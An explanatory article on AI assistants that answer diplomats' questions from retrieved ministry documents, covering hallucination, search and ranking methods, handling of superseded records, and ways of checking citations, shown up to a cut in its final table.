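# AI assistants for diplomats that answer from retrieved sources

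## What diplomats need from information, and what a retrieval-grounded assistant is

A retrieval-grounded assistant is an AI assistant that searches a set of documents and answers from the passages it finds, citing them. Foreign ministries and international organisations now give their staff such tools to search old reporting, prepare briefs and draft text. Whoever uses the answer remains responsible for it. Among these tools, StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, has the fullest public record.

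Research on AI assistants for diplomats is new. Bano, Chaudhri and Zowghi (2023), in *The Role of Generative AI in Global Diplomatic Practices*, collected 230 scholarly articles on diplomacy and digital technology and found none about ChatGPT or similar systems. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the tools themselves and from experiments in related fields.

### Cables, briefs and clearance

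Diplomats spend much of their day reading and writing. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, former diplomat Slunkin (2025) lists some of the tasks for which his colleagues already use AI: going through the daily news, studying the biographies of counterparts, checking facts, taking meeting notes, preparing briefing books and adjusting the tone of public statements.

The central document in diplomatic work is the cable, a formal written report or instruction sent between an embassy and its ministry. Under the State Department's older *Correspondence Handbook*, each telegram had addressees who were to act on it and others who received it for information only, and an approving official authorised its release. In 2023 State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day, or about 2.3 million a year, on top of media summaries, trade analyses and structured reports from 270 embassies and consulates.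 The daily figure comes from *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, by the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which finances IT projects in US agencies and paid for the Department's AI programme. TMF does not break the number down by subject, so it is a poor guide to how much political reporting any one officer faces, but nobody could read more than a small fraction of the total.

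Cables also carry instructions from the capital to posts. On 16 July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent posts around the world talking points against the claim that Washington holds a "kill switch" over American technology, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk*. An officer meeting a foreign official the following week would have needed that text and to know whether any earlier instruction on the subject still applied.

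Diplomats preparing a brief usually need to know what their side said last time and how the other side answered. Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy* (2026), describes a ministry's institutional memory as the accumulated record of who said what, when and why. Before a minister meets a counterpart, someone has to search that record and condense what they find into a page or two of background and speaking points.

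The draft then goes through clearance, the round of approvals required before a diplomatic text is sent. The State Department publishes its rules in *Action and Clearance Procedures*. One office, called the action office, prepares the document and sees it through to completion. Every office with a substantial interest should clear it. Clearing officers do this by marking "ok" next to their names; a note such as "info" does not count. Offices with only a collateral interest do not clear the document, but the action office must consult them and tell the clearing offices about any dissent. If two offices cannot agree, the action office sends the proposal and the dissent to an authority above both. In an emergency, the action bureau may skip clearance but is responsible for that decision.

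The same rules make the originating bureau responsible for the accuracy, completeness and tone of ordinary outgoing correspondence, even if an assistant drafts it in a minute. Faster drafting may also add to the work of the clearing offices, which have to check more text in the same time. A clearing officer who cannot see where a sentence came from must either repeat the search or trust it.

### Officers leave and the files stay

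Diplomats who know the record regularly move to new posts. According to the State Department's *About Foreign Service Assignments*, an officer's first two overseas tours typically last two years each. The encyclopedia entry *US Foreign Service* gives two to three years as the general interval and explains it as a guard against "clientitis", the habit of taking the host country's side. This deliberate turnover also causes a loss of institutional memory.

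In The Foreign Service Journal (2021), a group of State Department employees estimated that staff transitions waste at least $10–20 million a year in time and resources. They described officers who start a new post with no transfer notes and no contacts. This is an insiders' estimate and best read as an order of magnitude. The complaint is old. In Government Executive's *Evolutionary State* (2011), Richard Boly, then head of the Department's eDiplomacy office, joked that world peace would be three times closer if the Department knew what it knows. In *Lifting the Fog of Foggy Bottom*, DeWalt, George and Spokojny (2023) still found useful knowledge buried under irrelevant material, forgotten when officials rotated, or confined to separate offices.

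Since then many officers have left altogether. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents them, says in *At the Breaking Point* (2025) that as many as one in four have left since January 2025. The association has taken a side in that dispute, and its count includes people whose agencies the government dismantled. Even a much smaller loss would leave diplomats with more questions that they can answer only from the files.

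Search cannot recover what a departing officer never wrote down, though. The Foreign Service Journal's collection of letters *Recapture Lost Institutional Memory* (2021) names two things the files lack, first-hand experience of a country and friendships with counterparts that began when both sides were junior.

### Language models and hallucination

A language model writes the assistant's answers. The Belfer Center's primer *AI for Diplomats* describes it as a system that predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. Developers first train the model on billions of words, then on examples of good answers, and then on human judgements of which answers are better. The model keeps no record of a conversation, so with each new message the software sends it the earlier messages again, along with instructions and any other material the developers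 choose to include.

The model therefore has two weaknesses for a ministry. It has learned nothing about events after its training cut-off, the date on which its training text ends. It also has not seen the ministry's own files, unless someone trained it on them.

The other weakness is hallucination, in which the model invents a statement or reference and presents it as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

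Their explanation starts with statistics. Imagine using the model as a judge of statements, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Test this judge on an even mix of true statements and random plausible errors. The model's own rate of error when it writes, err, then has a lower bound in terms of the judge's rate of misclassification, err_iiv:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

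Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is tiny for a question like a birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. Roughly, a model errs at least twice as often in writing statements as in judging whether they are valid. Judging arbitrary facts is close to guesswork because there is no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

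Diplomatic facts are often arbitrary in this way. No one can infer from general knowledge of a country what its deputy minister told an ambassador in one meeting, and the only written record may be a single cable.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) identifies another cause, human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. That conclusion depends on counting any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as an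 error, so by their definition a model that always gave that reply would make no errors. There is also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Neither the proof nor this evidence gives an error rate for the questions a desk officer asks.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-grounded assistants use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, the software searches the corpus, which is the set of documents the assistant can access, for relevant passages. It adds the most promising few to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes an answer from that material, with citations that each link a statement to the passage meant to support it. A statement counts as supported if a careful reader would accept it based on the cited passage alone.

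Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name and the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected a language model, small by present standards, to an index of Wikipedia split into 21 million 100-word passages, and trained the search and the writing together. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one in each pair written by this system and the other by the same kind of model without retrieval, and judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other more factual in 7.1%.

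Lewis and colleagues ran one test with questions a foreign ministry might ask. They listed 82 offices of world leaders that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from either date.

| Index | Correct on 2016 leaders | Correct on 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

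Replacing the documents between the two runs updated most of the model's answers without retraining, so the technique suits an institution whose facts change weekly. The same table also shows that an assistant with an outdated corpus will give outdated answers. About three answers in ten were wrong even with the right index, but that result comes from a 2020 system and can't be used to judge current ones.

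Lewis and colleagues also looked at cases in one set of questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The system still answered 11.8% of these correctly, partly from what the model had learned in training. For a ministry, this means an answer can be true even when the passages shown with it do not support it, and the reader cannot tell whether the model knew the answer or guessed correctly. The 2020 system did not write citations; developers added those later. Retrieval does not end hallucination either, and Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers models that search.

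### Why the source matters more in diplomacy

Fluent text is no longer hard to produce. Slunkin quotes Nathaniel Fick, then US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, who in 2023 had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting and found them "close enough to be scary" when he compared them with the State Department's. But the offices behind the Department's version could say where each line came from.

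A loose paraphrase is riskier in diplomacy than in most office work because diplomatic wording carries commitments. A government that "is prepared to consider" a proposal has not agreed to it, and a summary that blurs the two misstates its position. If an ambassador then repeats the misstatement to that government, the result is at best an awkward correction, and at worst the government takes it for pressure or bad faith. Slunkin notes that even minor changes of wording at summits can provoke a political backlash or block a multilateral text.

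Approved terms can also change overnight. In September 2026 the State Department ordered diplomats in its international organizations bureau to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in all communications, as ABC News reported in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). An assistant that accurately quoted the previous month's guidance would have given those diplomats the wrong term. Diplomats need to see a document's date and status as well as its text.

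A minister may have to defend a claim before parliament, the press or a foreign ambassador, and cannot do so by saying that the assistant wrote it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who built an AI assistant for his own use, said in Mint's *Singapore's top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI* (2026), "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

A citation lets an official see who made a claim and when, but the official still has to judge whether to believe it. Diplomats know this limit well from cables, which may faithfully report what a contact claimed even when the contact was lying.

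### Four tasks

How much harm a bad answer can do depends on how closely the assistant is involved in the decision. The four tasks below involve it to different degrees. The examples use an imaginary dispute over fishing licences.

| Task | Example | What an official can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | List the cables since 2022 that mention the dispute | The cables themselves |
| Summarising | Describe the other side's position on one page | The cited passages, and any that the summary left out |
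| Proposing options | Suggest replies to a new demand, with speaking points | Sources for the facts; no source for the choice of options |
| Deciding | Choose the reply and instruct the embassy | Law, policy and the judgement of the person who answers for it |

The scale has a precedent in automation research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The four tasks here split selecting a decision in two, because listing possible replies and choosing one are different acts in a ministry, often done by people of different rank. Carrying out the action matters for agents, which are AI systems that take steps of their own, such as opening files or sending forms.

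Citations help most with the first two tasks. For the third, they can show that each fact in an option is sound, but not whether the assistant left out a better option. The Belfer Center places AI within the first three tasks, as a tool that structures information and generates options while people supply the judgement. Mohan expects people to be more tempted to let such systems decide as the systems get better at modelling crises and negotiations.

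The boundaries between the tasks are also less firm than the table suggests. A summary that omits a caveat can settle a question before anyone has discussed it. An official who always signs the first option listed, out of automation bias, has handed the fourth task to the assistant, regardless of the rules.

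## How the assistant finds passages in a ministry's files

An assistant can only summarise or propose from the passages its search returned, so a failed search makes those summaries and proposals unreliable. *StrucChunk* (2026) cites an earlier study of commercial legal research tools in which retrieval failures accounted for roughly 40 to 50% of the errors.

This section uses one invented example throughout. A desk officer asks whether country B has changed its position on permits for repairing undersea telecommunications cables. Repair ships may need B's permission to work in its waters. The ministry holds a 2023 diplomatic cable reporting that B demands a permit for every repair. It also holds a 2026 note that supersedes the diplomatic cable and records that B now asks only for advance notice.

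### Preparing the files

Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. *Free to play* (Hopp, 2024) describes how UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) prepares documents for the assistant it built. The software extracts plain text from PDF, Word and web files, using optical character recognition for scanned pages. It can attach metadata, such as the document's date and author. It then cuts the text into passages, computes an embedding for each (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the embeddings in a database. When someone asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. Hopp notes that the model receives only these passages, not the rest of the database.

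Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later. If character recognition garbles a scanned annex, searches will probably miss it, and the officer will see an answer with no sign that anything is missing.

Passages have no agreed length. Lewis and colleagues used 100 words in 2020. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) used 512 tokens and repeated 50 of them in the next passage, so that a sentence at the boundary would appear whole in at least one. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test set of Canadian court decisions, tried limits from 1,024 to 8,192 characters. A short passage can match a question closely but loses its surrounding context, while a long one mixes several subjects in a single embedding and uses up the model's input sooner.

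Metadata restores some of the context lost when documents are cut into passages. Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, asked two experts to judge whether passages from national climate laws and submissions to the UN were relevant to given questions. The experts could not judge some passages without more context. One that begins "the minister is responsible for" does not identify the minister, and judging whether a passage is relevant to a question about Tajikistan's approach to adaptation requires knowing whether Tajikistan published the document. A ministry would want to record at least the date, author, addressee, language and status of each text, and who may retrieve it.

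The last step is indexing. For keyword search, the software builds a list of every word and the passages that contain it, like the index of a book. For embedding search, it arranges the passages' embeddings so that it can find the ones nearest to the question's embedding without comparing the question to every passage.

### Searching by words and by meaning

Many assistants rewrite the question before they search. If the officer follows up with "and what do their neighbours say?", the software has to replace "their" with the name of country B. It can also add synonyms, such as "submarine" for "undersea". In another technique, HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical answer and the software searches with the embedding of that answer; *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) describes and adapts it. HyDE looks risky for a question about change, because if the hypothetical answer assumes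 that B still demands permits, its embedding will probably lie close to the 2023 cable.

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25. It gives a passage P a score for the question Q by adding up a contribution from each word t in the question:

score(P, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, P) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, P) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |P| / avg)]

IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)]

Here f(t, P) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |P| is the passage's length, and avg is the average length of all passages. N is the number of passages in the index, and n(t) is the number that contain the word. The constants k₁ and b are commonly set to 1.2 and 0.75.

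IDF makes rare words count for more. This matters in a ministry, where "cable" is common because it also means a telegram. Suppose the index has a million passages, of which 900,000 contain "cable" and 200 contain "undersea". Then "cable" has an IDF of 0.11 and "undersea" has an IDF of 8.51, about 80 times as much. The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and adjusts for length. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the factor never exceeds 2.2. The term with b lowers the score of long passages because they contain more words of every kind.

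Embedding search instead compares the direction of two lists of numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Hopp gives the example of "mountain" and "hill", which share almost no letters but have similar embeddings.

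Each method misses things that the other finds. Keyword search is good at finding names, treaty articles and reference numbers. It fails if the question uses "undersea cables" and the document uses "submarine telecommunications lines", or if the document is in another language. Embedding search can handle both cases but is poor at telling exact details apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that when a policy changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, a question about the deadline is almost equally similar to both versions.

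### Merging the two lists

Running both searches gives two ranked lists, which the software must combine. It can't simply add the scores, since BM25 has no upper limit and cosine similarity never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

A passage missing from one list gets no points from that list. The constant 60 keeps first place from counting too much. First place adds 1/61 to a passage's score and second place adds 1/62, a difference of less than 2%.

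In the undersea-cable case, suppose the searches produce the ranks below and no other passage ranks high on both lists.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 cable: B demands a permit for every repair | 1 | 4 | 0.0320 |
| 2026 note: B now asks only for advance notice | 5 | 1 | 0.0318 |
| 2025 brief on repair permits in country C | 3 | 3 | 0.0317 |
| 2024 meeting record: B is reviewing its rules | 6 | 2 | 0.0313 |
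| 2022 press line on fishing permits in B's waters | 2 | 9 | 0.0306 |
| 2026 annex, in B's language: permits still apply within 12 nautical miles of the coast | not found | 7 | 0.0149 |

The 2023 cable uses the officer's words, so it ranks first on the keyword list, and it ranks fourth on the embedding list. The 2026 note uses "submarine lines" and "maintenance vessels" instead, so it ranks fifth by keyword but first by meaning on the embedding list. The sums are 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 for the cable and 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318 for the note. The outdated cable scores higher because neither ranking accounts for which document is in force.

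Many systems then use a second model to rerank the leading passages, reading each one together with the question. This takes longer than comparing embeddings, so it is practical only for a short list. Reranking helps put relevant passages first but does little to keep out outdated ones. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large test from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. With the better of their two embedding models, a reranker raised the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 73% to 78%, but it also raised the share with an outdated passage from 55% to 57%.

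A reranker that sees dates may make the opposite mistake and favor newer passages too much. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. Language models used as rerankers moved the passages with newer dates up the list. This preference would help an officer who wants B's current position but hurt one who is reconstructing what B said in 2023.

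Finally, the software fills the model's input, usually with a handful of passages and their metadata. The order of the passages can affect the answer. Ouyang and colleagues gave models one current and one outdated passage, each with its date. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions fully correctly with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the older passage first, at 70% compared with 42%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order, but a ministry that changes its model would be wise to test the order again.

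### How much of the relevant material a search finds

The usual measure of retrieval is recall at k, the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first k results. Four passages in the table are relevant to the officer's question: the 2023 cable, the 2024 record, the 2026 note and the 2026 annex. Three of them are in the top five, so recall at 5 is 0.75. This measure ignores the order of the top five, so ranking the outdated cable first doesn't lower it. It also doesn't show that the missing passage contains the exception. Without that passage, the assistant would wrongly tell the officer that B has dropped permits altogether.

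The closest published test to a ministry's archive gave much lower numbers. Juhasz and colleagues sampled 550 climate laws, policies and UN submissions from governments around the world, averaging 80 pages each, and generated two questions for each document. The best methods reached a recall of about 0.28 in their top 10 results and 0.48 in their top 20. Each search covered only the document the question was about, which is easier than searching an archive. But the embedding models were small and no longer new in 2024, and the researchers considered their questions harder than typical user questions. The recall figures are also estimates, because a language model judged which passages were relevant, and it identified 69% of the passages that experts considered highly relevant.

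Combining the two kinds of search does not always help. *RAGentA* (Besrour, He and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 500 generated questions on a large collection of web pages. Recall at 20 was 0.50 for BM25, 0.49 for embeddings and 0.57 for a weighted sum of the two. But when Juhasz and colleagues tried a weighted sum on their policy documents, it did slightly worse than the best embedding search alone. The two teams scaled and weighted the scores differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. A ministry would have to test whether combining the searches helps on its own files.

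Results are far better when the question identifies the document. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) searched French tax law with BM25 and embeddings, merged the results by reciprocal rank fusion, and had the software choose the version by date. The right version of the right article was among the first five results for 99% of 209 questions, but 84% of the questions gave the article number. The equivalent for a diplomat is a question that gives the diplomatic cable's reference number, which the undersea-cable question does not.

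### Superseded and contradictory documents

Date and status fields would repair the undersea-cable ranking. Suppose the ministry's records include the following.

| Field | 2023 cable | 2026 note |
|---|---|---|
| Date of document | 14 March 2023 | 9 February 2026 |
| Position valid from | 14 March 2023 | 1 January 2026 |
| Position valid until | 31 December 2025 | open |
| Status | superseded by the 2026 note | current |

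If the officer asks what B's position is now, the software can exclude superseded documents, which moves the note to the top. For a question about B's position in June 2024, it can use the same fields to select the cable. But the officer asked whether B has changed its position, and answering that requires both documents. A filter that admits only current texts would remove the cable, so the software should keep both documents and give the model their dates and status.

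The table has two kinds of date because a position can change before the ministry records the change. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes valid time, when a rule has effect, from transaction time, when the official system recorded it. On 20 January 2026, B had already changed its position, but the ministry had not yet recorded this. A brief drafted from the files that day would have matched the record but misstated B's position, and anyone reviewing it later would need to know both.

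Legal research offers the best evidence that these fields work. Successive versions of a French tax article often differ by a single figure. The standard corporate tax rate, for instance, fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, while the article number stayed the same. Cymbler and colleagues note that embeddings can hardly distinguish such versions. The official database gives each version a start date, an end date and a status. When the software used these, eleven language models answered 98% of questions correctly on average, compared with 3% when they received only the current text. The 98% is more informative, because the researchers had selected questions whose answer no longer appeared in the current text, which almost guaranteed a low score without the fields.

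Prior and colleagues found a smaller but still large benefit in German law. They generated questions with a language model and kept 312 after legal experts checked them. Their software read the date of the events from each question and kept only the versions of the law valid on that date. On questions about a single older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion 79 to 81% of the time with this filter, 64% with web search and 35% from memory. When the researchers removed the filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right conclusion only 44 to 50% of the time even with the filter, so finding the right text did not guarantee a right answer.

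Questions about change are harder than questions about one version. Huwiler and colleagues tested 100 questions on 34 software manuals and release notes. Ordinary retrieval answered 58% correctly. A system that recorded the order of versions and listed the differences between consecutive ones in advance answered 90% correctly. On the 20 questions about what had changed, ordinary retrieval scored 25% and the version-tracking system 70%. The test was small, and software manuals have clear version numbers, but the officer's question is also about change.

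An easier remedy is to lower the scores of older documents without marking any as superseded. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with keyword search over current and old copies of Wikipedia articles.

| Search | Current document in the top five | Outdated document in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Without date weighting | 87% | 88% |
| With date weighting | 70% | 50% |

Date weighting cut the outdated documents but also lost many of the current ones. In diplomacy it has a further drawback, since a treaty from 1982 may still be binding while last month's talking points no longer apply.

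Outdated passages cause more errors than irrelevant ones. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions fully correctly when given the right passage and two irrelevant ones. Replacing one of the irrelevant passages with an outdated one lowered this to 81% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4% to 14%. Published scores for legal assistants seldom reveal such errors. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 53 legal test sets from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether the model used the right version of the law.

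Unlike amendments to statutes, changes in a foreign government's position have no official record. If B's deputy minister tells an ambassador over lunch that permits are "no longer a priority", someone has to decide whether that is a new position. For unclear transitions in law, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that software either rely on an authoritative act or flag the case for a person to interpret. The same rule would suit diplomatic files. The action office could set the status when it clears a new note, though this would give that office one more task.

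Sometimes two documents conflict and neither supersedes the other. The embassy in B may report that the transport ministry has dropped permits, while the mission to the UN reports in the same week that B's delegate defended them. Both reports may be accurate, because governments disagree internally and say different things to different audiences. Showing only the newer cable would hide this conflict, which is the most useful finding. The assistant should present both reports, with their authors, dates and speakers, and not choose between them.

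### Lost context and less-used languages

Cutting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception, as with the annex in the example. It can also make passages from different documents look alike. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues searched 362 confidentiality agreements for clauses from a particular one (*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, 2025). More than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement, because such contracts share most of their wording and differ mainly in names and dates. Diplomatic notes and routine reporting also repeat set phrases, so a passage about permits in country C could easily turn up in place of one about country B.

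To fix this, they had a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document and put it at the start of every passage from that document. This greatly reduced the errors, though the rate stayed comparatively high for the confidentiality agreements. A plain summary worked better than one that legal experts had designed to bring out the distinguishing details. *StrucChunk* proposes a related method of cutting legal texts at clause boundaries and adding the headings above each clause to the passage. A third option is to search short passages but give the model a longer text. Prior and colleagues did this by using each matching passage to look up the full statutory section. In the officer's case, that would bring in the annex only if it were part of the same document as the note or the metadata linked the two.

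Search quality also varies with where a document comes from. In the tests by Juhasz and colleagues, every method ranked passages worst for documents from South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa, while results for Europe and Central Asia were among the best. The gap between regions was wider for embedding search than for BM25. The tests compared regions rather than languages, so they do not show how much of the gap is due to translation, scan quality or layout. Still, some languages are scarce in the text that embedding models learn from, so weaker results in those languages are to be expected. A foreign ministry may depend on its archive most for countries in the regions with the worst results, where it has few specialists. One precaution is to index both the original text and a translation, so that an officer's English query can also match the translation by keyword.

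### When the archive holds nothing

Embedding search always returns something, because some passage is always nearest to the question. If the ministry had no documents on B and undersea cables, the officer's question would still retrieve the brief on country C and the press line on fishing permits. The software can discard passages below a minimum similarity, but a high minimum also removes relevant passages with unusual wording.

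How the assistant answers after the search depends on the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models tended to admit uncertainty when the search had returned neither a current nor an outdated answer, but became confidently wrong when it had returned only an outdated one. The officer's archive would therefore be more dangerous if it lacked only the 2026 note than if it also lacked the 2023 cable, because the assistant would find the cable and report that B still demands permits. Juhasz and colleagues found that some models, mostly smaller ones, began with the prescribed refusal and then answered the question anyway.

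A search may return nothing because B never raised the matter, nobody reported it, the scan is unreadable, or the officer lacks access to the file. An empty result therefore supports the statement "no document found after March 2023", but not "no change found", which is a claim about B. If the assistant lists the period, posts and languages it searched, the officer has a reason to telephone the embassy before writing that nothing has changed.

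### Longer inputs and repeated searches

Language models now accept much longer inputs than in 2020, but an assistant still needs search to cover a whole archive. If a cable averaged only 500 tokens, the State Department's output for a single day in 2023 would exceed three million tokens, too many for a model that accepts one million, and a year's would exceed a billion. A single dossier may not need search. Forty documents on undersea cables might come to 100,000 tokens, so the note, the annex and the 2023 cable could all fit in the model's input in full, with no exceptions cut off.

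More text can also make the model less accurate. Cymbler and colleagues mention briefly that models were less accurate when given the full text of long tax articles than when given extracts chosen for the question. A reasonable compromise is to use the search to select the dossier, then give the model the whole dossier with the dates and status of each document attached.

Other assistants search repeatedly. The model reads the first results, writes a new query, and continues until it has enough material, though it may stop too soon. For the officer's question, it could find the 2023 cable, then search for anything that supersedes it, then search again in B's language and find the annex.

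The measured benefit of searching varies. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models a search tool for Thai law, and 27 did better with it than without it, while six did worse. The best scored 7.78 out of 10 on a scale based on the Thai bar examination. Besrour and colleagues had their system check its answer for gaps and search again to fill them, but concluded that the second search added little.

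Searching the open web repeatedly is less dependable than searching a well-kept archive. In the German tests by Prior and colleagues, models with web search did markedly better on recent law than on older law, but the gap was not significant with the dated archive. Two of the three models compared, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2, wrote their own queries. On questions about a single older provision, web search raised Claude's score from 35% to 64%, while ChatGPT's fell from 50% to 47%.

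Repeated search also depends on what the index contains. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), which trains models to search Chinese law, marks provisions with the dates they were in force. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 models after replacing current Thai law in the index with the law in force on the date of each case. The models that used the search tool recovered some of the points they had lost to outdated or missing provisions, and those that did not search recovered none.

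## How answers are tied to their sources, and how often the citations hold

Suppose the officer who asked about country B and repair permits receives this answer.

| Statement | Cited documents | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| In March 2023, B demanded a permit for every repair. | 2023 cable | Yes |
| In 2024, B was reviewing its rules. | 2024 meeting record | Yes |
| Since January 2026, B has asked only for advance notice. | 2026 note | Yes |
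| B has therefore changed its position since 2023. | 2023 cable and 2026 note | Yes, taken together |
| B did so because cable operators complained. | 2024 meeting record | No |

The meeting record contains nothing about B's reasons. The cause given in the model's answer is fabricated, though the document cited for it is real. An officer might well want to use the claim, since it seems to show who has influence in B.

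### Three ways to produce a citation

The simplest method is to instruct the model to cite a passage at the end of each statement as it writes. This adds a few words to the answer and no extra processing, and software can easily reject a reference to a passage that the search never returned. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that two small older models left 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences without a citation. Large current models follow the format far more reliably, but a well-formed citation doesn't show that the passage supports the statement.

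Another method is to look for support after the answer is written. The software runs a new search for each statement, or compares each statement with the passages it already has, using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. This takes more computation, since five statements and six passages require 30 comparisons. But the citation no longer depends only on the choice of the model that wrote the answer, and a good checker would reject the claim about cable operators.

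Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, proposed that such a checker return one of three verdicts: the source supports the statement, contradicts it, or lacks the information to do either. In one of their examples, an answer put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% but cited a page that gave 3.81%, which is a contradiction. For the claim about cable operators, the source lacks the information. An officer would correct a contradicted figure but might ask the embassy about a missing reason. The checkers that Yue and colleagues tested often overlooked numbers and contextual details, though these were models from 2023.

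Checkers can also fail in some languages. Qi and colleagues compared one large checker's verdicts with human verdicts in five languages. The verdicts matched 84 to 87% of the time in Finnish, Japanese and Russian, but only 50% in Telugu and 34% in Bengali. With machine translation added, the rate rose to about 83% in both Telugu and Bengali. A ministry should probably translate documents like B's annex, which is in B's own language, before checking citations to them.

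Neither method shows where the model got a statement. *ContextCite* and MIRAGE try to measure that directly. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random selections of sentences from the model's input and recompute how probable the original answer is each time. They then fit a simple equation to the results:

ln[p(v) / (1 − p(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence stays in the input and 0 if the software deletes it, and so on for all d sentences. The term p(v) is the probability the model gives the original wording with that input, and b is a constant. Each weight w estimates how much its sentence contributed. The equation uses log-odds because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

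Suppose the statement that B asks only for advance notice has a probability of 0.90 when the 2026 note is in the input and 0.10 when it isn't. The log-odds are then 2.20 and −2.20, which gives the note a weight of about 4.4. Removing the brief on country C changes nothing, so its weight is 0. If every weight is close to zero, the model probably took the statement from memory, although the weights can also be close to zero when several passages repeat a fact and one of them usually remains after the deletions.

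In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 deletions for an input of 98 sentences. Each deletion requires another run of the model, though only to score text it has already written. The software also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which some suppliers may not provide.

MIRAGE, the method of Qi and colleagues, looks at the model's internal calculations. For each word of the answer, it compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved passages:

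m = Σ P(word with passages) × ln[P(word with passages) / P(word without passages)]

The sum covers every word that could come next. If there are only two candidates, "notice" and "permits", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when the passages are present and 0.2 and 0.8 when they are absent, m is 0.9 × ln 4.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.125, or about 1.15. For a word the model would have written anyway, such as "the", m is close to zero. Where m is high, MIRAGE calculates which words in the passages influenced the prediction most and turns them into a citation. Its citations agreed with human judgements 87% of the time across the five languages after tuning on 142 annotated examples, and 83% without tuning. A ministry can use MIRAGE only with a model whose internal values it can read, which rules out closed models accessed through a supplier's interface.

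| Method | Extra cost | What a citation shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites as it writes | A few words | The model linked the statement to this passage |
| A check afterwards | One judgement for each statement and passage | The passage supports the statement, if the checker is right |
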